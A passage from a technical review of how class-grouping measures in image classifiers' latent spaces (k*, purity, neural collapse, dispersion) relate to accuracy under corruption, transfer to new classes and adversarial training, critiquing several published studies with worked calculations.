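Athreya and Rosen ran a similar test on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with images damaged to varying degrees. They used the same ViT, again with 200 images, and averaged the results over three samples. The table gives the number of components at the last layer and the purity of the whole sample. "Per-class purity" means the same as homogeneity when all classes are the same size, as they are here.

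| Images | Accuracy | Components | Global purity | Per-class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Random noise, severity 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Random noise, severity 3 | 75.2% | 83 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Random noise, severity 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 81.8% | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
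| JPEG compression, severity 5 | 80.0% | 89 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Per-class purity correlates with accuracy at about 0.96 across all 13 conditions that Athreya and Rosen list. Global purity stays between 0.92 and 0.96 throughout. They conclude from this that damaged classes break into pure fragments without mixing.

With 128 components among 200 images, however, high global purity is nearly automatic, because most components contain only one image and so count as pure. A per-class purity of 0.37 means that about 74 images lie in the largest component of their class. There are at most ten such components, so the other 126 images are spread over at least 118 components, and at least 110 of these images must be the only one in their component. A global purity of 0.95 leaves ten images in the minority of their component, and all ten must be among the 90 or fewer images that share a component. That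 is at least 11% of them, compared with about 4% for clean images. This estimate is rough because the figures are averages, but it suggests that mixing more than doubled among the images that still formed groups.

Athreya and Rosen's choice of distance scale also keeps purity high, because they choose the scale that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Putting each image in its own group scores 0.715, so the chosen scale can't score less. At a homogeneity of 0.37, purity must therefore be at least 0.86, however the noise changes the latent space. The chosen scale scored 0.93 for clean images and about 0.78 for the strongest noise, which is not far above the score for no grouping.

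In another experiment, they turned 10% of the pixels black or white. The same network's accuracy fell from 96% to 62%, and most classes merged into a single component early in the process, which suggests mixing.

The CIFAR-10-C figures show that classes lose their cohesion, but not whether the pieces stay apart from other classes. Checking the nearest neighbour of each isolated image would help to settle this. If the neighbour usually had the same label, the class would have shattered into separate pieces. If not, it would have mixed with other classes. Another option is to set the distance scale on clean images and use the same scale for the damaged ones.

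### CLIP-type models on many datasets

The broadest comparison is the 2024 study by Kotyan and colleagues, which names 25 datasets and took its CLIP-type models from the public OpenCLIP library. Twelve of the datasets contain ordinary photographs, including CIFAR-10 and sets of pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Three contain specialised images, two of them satellite or aerial views and the third tissue images (Patch Camelyon). Four test structure, using computer-generated scenes (CLEVR), handwritten digits, sentences rendered as pictures, and street scenes filmed from a car. The other six are related to ImageNet, such as ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings.

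The main text uses scatter plots to show that Γ′ tends to be lower when zero-shot accuracy is higher. It gives no correlation coefficients, so readers have to judge the strength of the trend by eye.

This evidence is better in one respect than the evidence from ordinary classifiers, because grouping and accuracy are less automatically linked. A CLIP-type model labels an image by comparing its vector with text vectors, whereas k* depends only on the image vectors. The model could therefore group all pictures of one aircraft tightly and still mislabel every one, if the text vector for that aircraft lay near a different group.

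The trend does not hold on the structured datasets (Patch Camelyon, GTSRB, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-O), where Γ′ hardly varies between models. Kotyan and colleagues suggest that gains in accuracy on these datasets come from a better projection, which separates the classes linearly, and not from the image encoder. If so, models can become more accurate without grouping concepts better, which limits the paper's general conclusion.

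A simpler explanation for some of these datasets is that images can look almost identical but have different labels. The usual tasks for CLEVR and the street scenes are to count objects or judge distances, and the rendered sentences are labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. An image's neighbours may therefore share its appearance but not its label. This explanation does not fit handwritten digits, because those images show little besides the digit.

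The measure may also work poorly on Patch Camelyon, which has only two classes, with about 16,000 images of each in the full test set. In a class that large, a small share of stray images is enough to make γ high. If Kotyan and colleagues used the full set, models could have improved considerably without much change in Γ′.

In GTSRB, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-O, by contrast, the classes mostly overlap and are less fractured, so Γ′ could have risen or fallen but did neither.

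### Separation between classes and compactness within them

A measure that needs true labels can't warn anyone about unlabelled images. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, developed one that does without them. They group images by the label the network predicts and calculate a dispersion score:

S = log [ Σⱼ mⱼ · ‖μ̄ − μⱼ‖² / (k − 1) ]

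Here k is the number of classes, mⱼ is the number of images that the network assigns to class j, μⱼ is the average of their vectors, and μ̄ is the average vector over all images. The score is high when the class averages are far from the overall average.

Three networks were trained on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, and each network was tested on 15 or 19 kinds of image damage, each at five severities. For a given network, a linear fit on the dispersion scores explained 95% to 99% of the variation in error across the damaged sets.

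Simpler signals also do well on such a benchmark, since almost any measure that worsens with severity will correlate with error. On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty of the network's own predictions explained 93% of the variation on average, compared with 97% for dispersion. Dispersion had a clearer advantage on TinyImageNet, where it explained 97%, compared with 85% for the best other method that needs no extra training. A slower method that retrains the network matched dispersion on TinyImageNet.

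Xie and colleagues found that compactness was largely unrelated to error for a ResNet-50 on damaged CIFAR-10 images. They measured compactness from the average squared distance between images and the centre of their predicted class. They called the result surprising, since compactness is supposed to make classes easy to tell apart.

If two classes lie on a line, centred at −10 and 10, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, almost no images fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If damage moves the centres to −2 and 2, about 16% do, even though each class is as compact as before. The error is also about 16% if the standard deviation grows to 10 while the distance between the original centres stays the same. Either compactness or separation can therefore predict error, depending on what the damage does to the latent space. The result suggests that, in this network,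 damage mainly pulls the class centres together.

Using predicted labels could also hide a loss of compactness, because the predicted classes can stay compact while the true classes spread out. If the representation of a dog image moves in among those of cat images and the network labels it "cat", the calculation counts it as a cat, and it fits well in that group.

Xie and colleagues support their score with a bound on the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve from the same vectors. For two equally common classes, it simplifies to

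Bayes error ≤ 2 / (4 + Δ)

where Δ is a distance between the classes. If Δ grows from 4 to 16, the bound falls from 25% to 10%. But one of the distances they propose for Δ, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the gap between classes relative to the spread within them. The bound therefore concerns separation and compactness together, whereas the dispersion score uses only raw distance. Doubling every coordinate raises the score and leaves Δ and the error unchanged. This does no harm when the network is fixed, as it was in their experiments, but it makes the score unsuitable for ranking different networks.

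Estimating error from a score also requires a line fitted to some damaged images with known labels. After that, the score works on unlabelled images, and it remained accurate with samples as small as 50. The estimate applies to one network under further damage of a similar kind.

### Distance from the training images

The distance between new images and the training images is a poor guide to accuracy. In one of Xie and colleagues' comparisons, two sets of damaged images were almost equally far from the training data (223.4 and 224.0 by a standard measure), but accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other.

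Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of a small ResNet on simulated images with heavy added noise, and counted a new image as an outlier if its nearest neighbour among the training images was unusually far away. In the four networks they examined closely, 48% to 92% of simulated images without the added noise were outliers, yet the networks labelled 91% to 99% of these images correctly. Only 16% to 32% of real radar images taken from similar angles were outliers, but accuracy was lower, at 69% to 87%.

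Across the 50 networks, the share of images that were not outliers correlated weakly with accuracy for the real images from similar angles (0.36), and the correlations for the other three sets were not statistically significant. Among those real images, though, outliers were harder to classify. One of the four networks labelled 52% of them correctly, against 76% of the rest, and the other three showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Distance from the training images therefore helps predict which images a network will get wrong, but is of little use for predicting which network will be more accurate.

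### What a grouping score would have to add

Anyone who has the labels needed to compute k* or homogeneity can also count the network's errors directly. As Athreya and Rosen say, per-class purity can indicate damage without a measurement of accuracy, but it needs the same labels. Such a score is useful only if it reveals something that accuracy on the same images does not.

Grouping may reveal damage that has not yet caused errors. Athreya and Rosen stored their ViT's weights as 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory. Accuracy on the 200 images fell from 96% to 94%, or by four images. Homogeneity fell from 0.85 to 0.80 in the last layer and from 0.71 to 0.61 in the layer before. They argue that accuracy understates the harm, but they did not test whether the compressed network performed worse with noise or unfamiliar images, so the looser grouping may be harmless.

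Grouping on ordinary images might also predict accuracy on altered ones. Athreya and Rosen examined a ResNet-50 as well, whose classes merged earlier than the ViT's on clean images. Under the same random noise, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 63.0%, while the ViT's fell from 96.0% to 91.5%. The network with better grouping therefore lost less accuracy, as predicted. But the ViT was also more accurate on clean images and had been trained on a larger version of ImageNet before CIFAR-10, so grouping may have had nothing to do with the difference.

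A fairer test would compare networks with equal accuracy on ordinary images but different grouping, to see whether the better-grouped ones lose less accuracy when the images change. ViT-B and ResNet-50 would be a natural first pair, since their accuracy differs by less than one point but their number of fractured classes differs by 283. The test would need many such pairs, because any two networks also differ in design and training. Kotyan and colleagues ran their cropped, rotated and noisy photographs only through ResNet-50, so their results do not include this comparison.

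## Grouping of training classes as a forecast for new classes

Measuring grouping on some classes and accuracy on others removes most of the built-in link between the two, because a network's mistakes about horses and cows can't loosen its groups of cats and dogs. If the tightness of the cat and dog groups still predicts how well a linear probe separates horses from cows, it is a genuine forecast of transfer under class shift. Tightness often does predict transfer, but usually in the opposite direction from the same-image results. Networks that pack their training classes more tightly tend to transfer worse.

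### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network labels all its training images correctly, because the loss that training minimises is still above zero. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late phase in three families of networks on seven image datasets. They observed four changes in the layer that feeds the classifier and named them neural collapse.

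The first property, NC1, is that the images of each class converge on their class average. The class averages also spread as far apart as possible, until they are equally far from the overall average and at equal angles to each other. With two classes the angle is 180°, and with ten it is about 96°. The classifier's weights line up with these averages, and the network comes to assign each image to the class whose average is nearest.

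The usual score for the first property has the same name:

NC1 = (1/C) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of images around their class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, a form of division that skips directions in which Σ_B is zero. In one dimension, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by C times the variance between them. If cats are centred at −10 and dogs at 10, each with a standard deviation of 2, NC1 is 4/(2 × 100) = 0.02. If the standard deviation falls to 0.2, NC1 falls to 0.0002.

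Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial attack tended to improve as collapse progressed. Those benefits concern new images of the training classes, and even these images do not collapse completely. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the relative variance within classes approached zero for training images but not for test images. With 50,000 training images instead of 12,500, the test images were more tightly grouped and the training images less so.

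### What a tight class can lose

Suppose a latent space has two coordinates. The first separates cats, centred at −10, from dogs, centred at 10. The second measures how striped an animal is, which varies within both classes but has the same average in each. Horses and zebras, which the network was not trained to label, both lie near 5 on the first coordinate, but horses are at −3 on the second and zebras are at 3.

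Stripes don't help to tell cats from dogs, so the network can shrink the second coordinate without making new errors. If that coordinate shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the cats and dogs form tighter groups, but horses and zebras are now only 0.06 apart. Small differences on the first coordinate then decide which animals are neighbours, and horses and zebras mix. A linear probe can still separate them by magnifying the second coordinate, but not if that coordinate disappears completely.

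Training can favour this outcome. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) cites a proof that, in a simplified model, every solution that minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights is fully collapsed.

The shrinking in this example doesn't change the NC1 score. Cats and dogs have the same average on the second coordinate, so Σ_B and its pseudo-inverse are zero in that direction, and NC1 leaves out the variation along it. If the standard deviation on the first coordinate is 1, NC1 is 0.005 both before and after. The averages of 100 classes span at most 99 dimensions, so in a 512-dimensional space NC1 leaves out the variation within classes in at least 413 dimensions. Features needed only for new classes could lie in those dimensions.

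Hui and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a network trained to distinguish two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes maps every image, including new ones, to one of two points. A classifier that uses only these points can give each point just one label. It can therefore identify at most two of the ten original classes, which limits its accuracy to 20%.

Real networks keep more information than this. When Yang and colleagues merged CIFAR-10 classes in pairs for training, a probe could still recover the original ten. However, Hui and colleagues found that tighter training groups went with lower accuracy after further training on finer classes. They trained a ResNet18 to separate four classes of vehicles from four classes of animals, saved it at several stages, and then trained each saved version further on the eight separate classes. Since the saved versions also differed in how long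 they had trained, collapse may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

### Nine objectives and one temperature

The comparison of nine training objectives by Kornblith and colleagues was an early sign that this happens at a larger scale. They measured class separation on the ImageNet training images as

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

where d_within is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and d_total is the average between all images. R² is 1 if all the vectors in each class point in exactly the same direction. The standard objective, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest value, 0.35, and squared error gave the highest, 0.85. The two kinds of network were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 77.0% and 77.2%. But when the researchers froze them and trained linear classifiers to recognise models of car, accuracy was 60.3% for softmax and 15.3% for squared error.

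Training objectives differ in more than how much they separate classes, so the researchers also varied only the temperature within one objective. A higher temperature produced tighter classes.

| Temperature | Class separation R² | ImageNet accuracy | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 74.9% | 73.4% | 62.9% | 91.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.48 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 51.8% | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 77.6% | 62.8% | 38.6% | 91.0% |
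| 0.08 | 0.77 | 77.6% | 53.7% | 25.7% | 89.3% |

Some tightening helped on ImageNet, but beyond a temperature of about 0.04 it brought no further gain there while transfer kept getting worse.

The pets dataset is an exception. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so the networks had already been trained on most of them. Kornblith and colleagues also trained new linear classifiers on the original 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 40,000 images that were not used in the earlier training. In this case, networks with greater class separation did better. The researchers conclude that such networks overfit to the training classes, not to the individual training images.

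They also classified the new images by their nearest neighbours, which is the study's closest measure of how well the new classes group. Accuracy on food fell from 60.9% with softmax to 27.7% with squared error, and on cars from 28.9% to 9.1%. New images were therefore less likely to have neighbours of their own class in the networks that grouped the training classes most tightly. Linear accuracy fell as well, so the useful features were probably missing or too faint for a probe to recover, not just outweighed by other features.

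This drawback applies to frozen features. Retraining the whole network on each new dataset gave an average accuracy between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine objectives. The objectives had mainly changed the last few layers, which retraining alters a great deal anyway. The choice of objective also affected accuracy on altered images of the training classes much less than it affected transfer.

### Detection and transfer pull apart

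Tightly clustered training classes can help a network detect that an image belongs to none of them. If cats and dogs occupy two small regions, a horse is more likely to fall outside both. Harun and colleagues found that stronger collapse correlated with better detection and worse transfer across the layers of one VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

The deepest of those layers are both the most collapsed and the most specialised for the training task, so the figures don't establish that collapse causes the difference. The figures are more useful for choosing which layer to take features from than for choosing between networks.

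Harun and colleagues used the contrast to build a network with a separate layer for each job. The main part, the encoder, supplies the features for transfer. They added a term to its loss that grows as images in a batch move closer to their nearest neighbours:

L_reg = −(1/N) · Σ log minⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

Here zᵢ is the vector of image i scaled to length 1, the minimum is over the other images in the batch, and N is the number of images. As two vectors approach each other, the logarithm falls without limit, so the penalty grows regardless of the images' labels. The researchers also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales each image's activations using the other images in the batch, with group normalisation, which doesn't use them.

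The encoder feeds into a projector, two layers whose weights stay fixed in the evenly spaced arrangement that neural collapse produces. The projector encourages tight classes, and the classifier on top of it is used for both ordinary labelling and detection. The table compares the encoder and projector with an ordinary version of each network, averaged over eight other datasets. Transfer error is how often a probe gets the new labels wrong, and detection error is the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones.

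| Network | Part | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| | encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| | projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| | encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| | projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| | encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
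| | projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In all three networks, the less collapsed encoder transfers better, while the more collapsed projector is better at detecting unfamiliar images. The gains over an ordinary network are less consistent. The encoder of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, beats its projector by 11 points in transfer but does no better than the ordinary ViT-Tiny, even though its NC1 is more than twice as high. Detection also remains poor, since even the best projector misses 65% of unfamiliar images.

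Other results in the same paper are evidence against NC1 as the main explanation. In VGG17, switching to group normalisation raised the encoder's NC1 from 1.40 to 2.18 and reduced transfer error by 10.1 points. Adding the nearest-neighbour penalty raised NC1 by about as much, from 1.31 to 2.18, but reduced the error by only 2.7 points. Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy left the encoder slightly less collapsed (NC1 of 2.27) but raised its transfer error from 41.9% to 59.6%. Something other than NC1 must account for most of that difference, perhaps variation in directions that NC1 does not measure.

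### Choosing between networks

Someone who wants to reuse a network has to choose between several that often have similar accuracy. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements on the training classes could guide this choice. Their main measures come from a theory of how easily flat boundaries separate clouds of points.

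Imagine projecting the latent space onto a few random directions and checking whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. The critical number, N_crit, is the smallest number of directions at which this works at least half the time. For P classes, the theory gives

N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff · (1 + 1/R_eff²))

The effective dimension D_eff is roughly the number of independent directions in which the images of a class vary, with more weight on the images that matter most for separating classes. The effective radius R_eff is the spread of a class relative to the size of its average vector. The effective utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has compressed its classes without making them easier to separate. It approaches 0 as classes shrink to points.

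A lower dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. One small RegNet, a type of image classifier, is available with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. Its effective dimension is 11.1 and its utility 0.93 with v1, compared with 8.6 and 0.91 with v2. If the radius were 1 for both, separating two classes would take about 11.9 random directions with v1 and 9.5 with v2. The v2 weights are more accurate on ImageNet, at 80.9% against 78.0%, but they transferred worse to eight of nine other datasets. A probe trained to classify types of aircraft reached 25.9% accuracy with v2, compared with 42.8% with v1.

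Chou and colleagues found this pattern first in smaller networks. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight penalty, three random starts and two training algorithms. All the networks labelled more than 99% of their training images correctly, and 88% to 95% of the test images. The researchers froze the networks and trained linear probes on CIFAR-100 and on shrunken ImageNet photographs. Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy differed greatly in how well they transferred, and those with higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 consistently transferred better. The relationship was about as strong when the researchers measured the geometry on the training images.

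CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted transfer weakly and inconsistently, and NC1 was less reliable than the two main measures. The participation ratio, a simpler estimate of dimension, also predicted transfer well. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are a class's variances along its main directions. The ratio is 10 for ten equal variances and about 1 when a single variance dominates. Shrinking a class equally in all directions leaves it unchanged. Transfer may therefore depend more on how many kinds of variation remain within a class than on how compact the class is.

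Comparing networks by the dimension of their classes makes sense only between trained networks of similar accuracy, because untrained networks have very high-dimensional classes but transfer badly.

The forecast does not carry over to label-preserving shift either. On CIFAR-10 images with noise, fog and other corruptions, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though an imperfect one, and the geometric patterns varied with the type of corruption.

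### The test on ImageNet networks

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures from a public library, each with v1 and v2 weights. The v2 weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. If one set had both a clearly higher effective dimension and a clearly higher utility, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. Across nine datasets, the predictions were right in 92 of 126 cases (73%), while choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%.

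The 37% appears to cover all 20 architectures, since it matches 67 of 180 comparisons. In the detailed results, ImageNet accuracy was right in only 40 (32%) of the 126 comparisons for which the markers yielded a verdict.

Always choosing v1, without measuring anything, is a stronger baseline and would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The comparisons cover 14 architectures (15 according to the paper's text), and the markers predicted v1 for 13 of them. Their whole advantage over this baseline comes from the other one, WideResNet-50, for which they correctly predicted v2. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, so the predictions are far from independent. It was sensible to make no prediction for six further architectures, because the published totals imply that v1 and v2 did about equally well on them.

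The verdicts were right for all 14 architectures on food and 13 on flowers, but only 7 on scenes and 4 on pets. The pet dataset shares most of its breeds with ImageNet, which gives networks specialised for ImageNet classes an advantage.

Shared classes don't explain the failure on large vision transformers. The prediction was right on four of nine datasets for ViT-L and on one of nine for ViT-H. For these networks, v1 only had a new linear classifier fitted to ImageNet, while v2 was fine-tuned end to end on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered the effective dimension of ViT-H from 9.9 to 8.3, as expected, but its accuracy on plant and animal species rose from 59.6% to 69.8%. Further training can evidently add useful features while compressing the training classes.

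The choice of marker matters less than the paper's emphasis on dimension and utility might suggest. Other markers and pairs of markers, including NC1 and the participation ratio, predicted correctly in 62% to 76% of the cases where they yielded a prediction, and some did slightly better than the main pair. Chou and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have found the best marker.

### When collapse reaches new classes

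Galanti and colleagues reached a more favourable view of collapse. They measured it for pairs of classes:

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances within the two classes, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of those classes. Unlike NC1, V counts variation in every direction. In the example with stripes, if the standard deviation within each class is 1 on the first coordinate and 3 on the second, shrinking the second to a hundredth of its size lowers V for cats and dogs from 0.025 to 0.0025.

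Galanti and colleagues treat classes the way learning theory usually treats images. A network trained on enough images tends to do well on new images from the same source. Similarly, if the training classes are a random sample from a large pool, a network that groups enough of them tightly should also group new classes from that pool. They prove a bound in which the gap between training classes and new ones shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training classes. The bound requires enough images per class and a network that keeps the averages of different classes apart, but nothing guarantees this separation for new classes.

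Tight new classes are easy to learn from a few examples. The paper shows that a classifier that picks the nearest class average has an error of at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n) for k classes with n labelled images each. This bound is loose. With five classes, five images each and V = 0.01, the bound is 77%, while guessing has an error of 80%. The bound is much stronger if the classes have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

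The experiments are more informative than the bound. The researchers trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, then tested them on tasks with five new classes and five labelled images per class. With more training classes, the new classes clustered more tightly and accuracy on them rose, but the training classes clustered less tightly because more classes are harder to tell apart. A follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), also found that collapse correlated strongly with accuracy on tasks with few examples.

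Hui and colleagues object that this is not collapse in the strict sense, which requires the variance to vanish as training continues, even with a limited number of images. In Galanti and colleagues' results, the new classes stayed much looser than the training classes on three of the four datasets. The objection is fair, but it concerns the term "collapse" more than the finding, since a classifier can separate new classes that haven't shrunk to points.

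### How both results can hold

The experiments of Galanti and colleagues and those of Kornblith and colleagues agree more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both, the networks that grouped their training classes most loosely transferred best, and accuracy on new classes was higher when the network grouped those classes better.

Whether tight grouping of the training classes extends to new classes depends on the kind of variation that training removes. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs can discard stripes, horns and hooves. This makes its training classes tighter but makes horses, zebras and cows harder to tell apart. A network trained to separate 60 kinds of animal needs most of those features. It can still discard variation such as lighting or the animal's position in the picture, which is mostly irrelevant to new animals too, so removing it tightens the new classes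 as well.

Training on many classes is not enough if the new task depends on different details. Kornblith and colleagues trained on 1,000 classes and still found much worse performance on cars, where the task is to tell one car model from another. Galanti and colleagues drew their training and test classes from the same pool, which is an easier test. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that datasets with more and richer labels might reduce the conflict, partly because they would more often include the new classes.

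This may also help explain why earlier studies of learning from a few examples disagree. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which greater class separation improved accuracy on new classes, and another in which a change that reduced separation improved accuracy.

### Could k* make the forecast?

None of these studies used k*, and the OpenCLIP study by Kotyan and colleagues measured grouping and accuracy on the same datasets. It is therefore still unknown whether the k* values of training classes predict transfer to new classes.

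The grouping of training classes may be a weak forecast for new classes. In a network that labels over 99% of its training images correctly, most of those images probably have nearly all the other images of their class as nearest neighbours, so their k* values are close to 1 and further compression can't raise them much. The skewness γ would then depend on a few stray images or be undefined. Two networks could also have the same k* values even if one had kept information about the stripes and the other had lost it.

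k* could vary more on test images of the training classes, but much of that variation would reflect the network's errors. The networks that Chou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 would suit a direct test, because they have similar accuracy but differ in how well they transfer. Researchers could compute the mean k* of the CIFAR-10 test images in each network and compare it with the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-100. They could also compute k* for the CIFAR-100 images to check whether the networks with better probe accuracy also group those classes better.

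## Adversarial attacks and adversarially trained models

The two k* papers seem to conflict on adversarial training. In 2023, Kotyan and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fracture ordinary ImageNet photographs more than standard networks of the same design do. In 2024, Kotyan and colleagues found less fracturing in the more robust models on RobustBench.

### Clean accuracy as a common cause

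The 2023 paper compares three pairs of networks on the same clean ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Fractured classes | Clustered classes | Mean k* | Γ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76.2% | 935 | 9 | 0.12 | 4.21 |
| | adversarial | 65.3% | 975 | 5 | 0.07 | 5.62 |
| WideResNet-50 | standard | 81.4% | 650 | 215 | 0.26 | 2.13 |
| | adversarial | 69.2% | 895 | 39 | 0.11 | 4.53 |
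| ViT-B | standard | 75.5% | 652 | 199 | 0.26 | 2.15 |
| | adversarial | 72.9% | 823 | 94 | 0.15 | 3.98 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in every pair, so fracturing may have increased simply because more clean photographs ended up among images of other classes.

The 2024 paper compares models that all had some form of robust training. Γ′, the average skewness across classes, tended to fall as either clean or robust accuracy rose, but the two accuracies are linked. A network that misclassifies an unaltered image also fails on it under attack, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Larger networks and more training data also tend to raise both. If grouping simply follows clean accuracy, adversarial training should make it worse, because it usually lowers clean accuracy, and the better models on RobustBench should still have better grouping than the weaker ones.

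Robust accuracy may be correlated with Γ′ only because both are correlated with clean accuracy. Suppose clean accuracy has a correlation of −0.8 with Γ′ and 0.8 with robust accuracy. If robust accuracy has no other connection to grouping, it will still have a correlation of −0.64 with Γ′.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by regressing the RobustBench models' mean k* on both clean and robust accuracy, controlling for differences in design. If robust accuracy still predicted grouping among models with equal clean accuracy, robustness would matter independently of clean accuracy. A more direct test would be to train a standard network on few enough images that its clean accuracy matches that of an adversarially trained network with the same design, then compare their k* values.

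The ViT-B pair suggests that lower clean accuracy only partly explains the increase in fractured classes. Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy by less than three points, yet the number of fractured classes rose by 171. The first neighbour from another class moved from about 13th place to 7th or 8th. By the rough calculation that links k* to errors, the lost accuracy alone should have moved it by less than one place.

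The adversarially trained ViT-B is also more accurate than the standard one within each category, with 68.9% against 68.1% on fractured classes, 88.3% against 85.0% on overlapped ones and 94.5% against 92.7% on clustered ones. It is less accurate overall only because more of its classes are fractured, the category with the lowest accuracy. It probably still labels many of the newly fractured classes fairly well, which would mean their grouping loosened more than their accuracy fell.

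The effect also differs between classes. Among the sixteen everyday classes, adversarial training cut the mean k* for elephants in the ResNet-50 from 0.62 to 0.33, but raised it for cars in the ViT-B from 0.56 to 0.62.

Robust models might not always lose so much clean accuracy. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems with classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. They proved that the greatest distance between the best boundary against attacks of size ε and the best ordinary boundary grows at most in proportion to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the ordinary boundary is. This result doesn't describe what current training achieves, but it allows for robust models with nearly full clean accuracy, which would be much easier to compare with ordinary models.

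### RobustBench averages that do not fit the counts

In the 2024 paper's CIFAR-10 results, the groups of models with lower average skewness have more fractured classes. Models trained against L∞ attacks have the lowest average skewness but the most fractured classes, while those trained against blur and noise have the highest average skewness but the fewest fractured classes.

The disagreement is so large that the numbers are barely consistent. The L∞ models have an average Γ′ of 0.38, so the γ values of their ten classes add up to 3.8 on average. These models have an average of 8.55 fractured classes, each with a γ above 0.5, so the fractured classes contribute more than 4.27. The remaining classes would have to bring the total down, but nearly all of them are overlapped, and an overlapped class can't have a γ below −0.5. Even if every overlapped class were at −0.5 and the rare clustered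 ones at −3, the fractured classes would average only 0.55, just above the 0.5 threshold.

The blur-and-noise models have the opposite problem. Their Γ′ of 1.76 means that the γ values add up to 17.6, but only about four classes are fractured. Those four must have an average γ of at least 4.1, a greater skew than ten classes mixed at random would give (about 3.5). Such a high skew is hard to believe for networks that classify CIFAR-10 well.

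Swapping the averages for these two groups would resolve both problems. The fractured classes of the L∞ models would then have an average γ of about 2, and Γ would rank the groups in the same order as the counts. The paper's separate comparison of two versions of one large WideResNet supports this explanation, since the version trained against L∞ attacks fractures the classes more than the L2 version. This is only one pair, so checking whether the averages were swapped would require the results for individual models. A swap in the summary would not change the trend within each group, which the paper shows in separate scatter plots.

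If the counts are right, the order of the groups may also reflect clean accuracy. Training against blur and noise usually lowers clean accuracy only slightly, while training against L∞ attacks usually lowers it the most.

The ImageNet averages make the two papers hard to compare. The L∞ models in the 2024 paper have 760 fractured classes on average and a Γ′ of 1.21. The standard WideResNet-50 in the 2023 paper has fewer fractured classes (650) but a much higher Γ′ (2.13). The number of photographs could explain this, because small classes can't have a high γ. RobustBench's standard ImageNet test uses 5,000 photographs, or about five per class, and the highest possible γ for a class of five is 1.5. If Kotyan and colleagues used that set, the values from the two papers are on different scales.

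### Well grouped and all wrong

In the 2023 paper, Kotyan and colleagues also attacked the ImageNet photographs and computed k* for the altered images.

| Network | Attack size | Accuracy | Mean k* | Γ′ | Fractured classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | none | 76.2% | 0.12 | 4.21 | 935 |
| | 2/255 | 0.0% | 0.06 | 5.70 | 980 |
| | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.05 | 5.85 | 986 |
| | 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.04 | 6.36 | 996 |
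| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | none | 65.3% | 0.07 | 5.62 | 975 |
| | 2/255 | 51.3% | 0.05 | 6.03 | 983 |
| | 4/255 | 36.7% | 0.04 | 6.31 | 990 |
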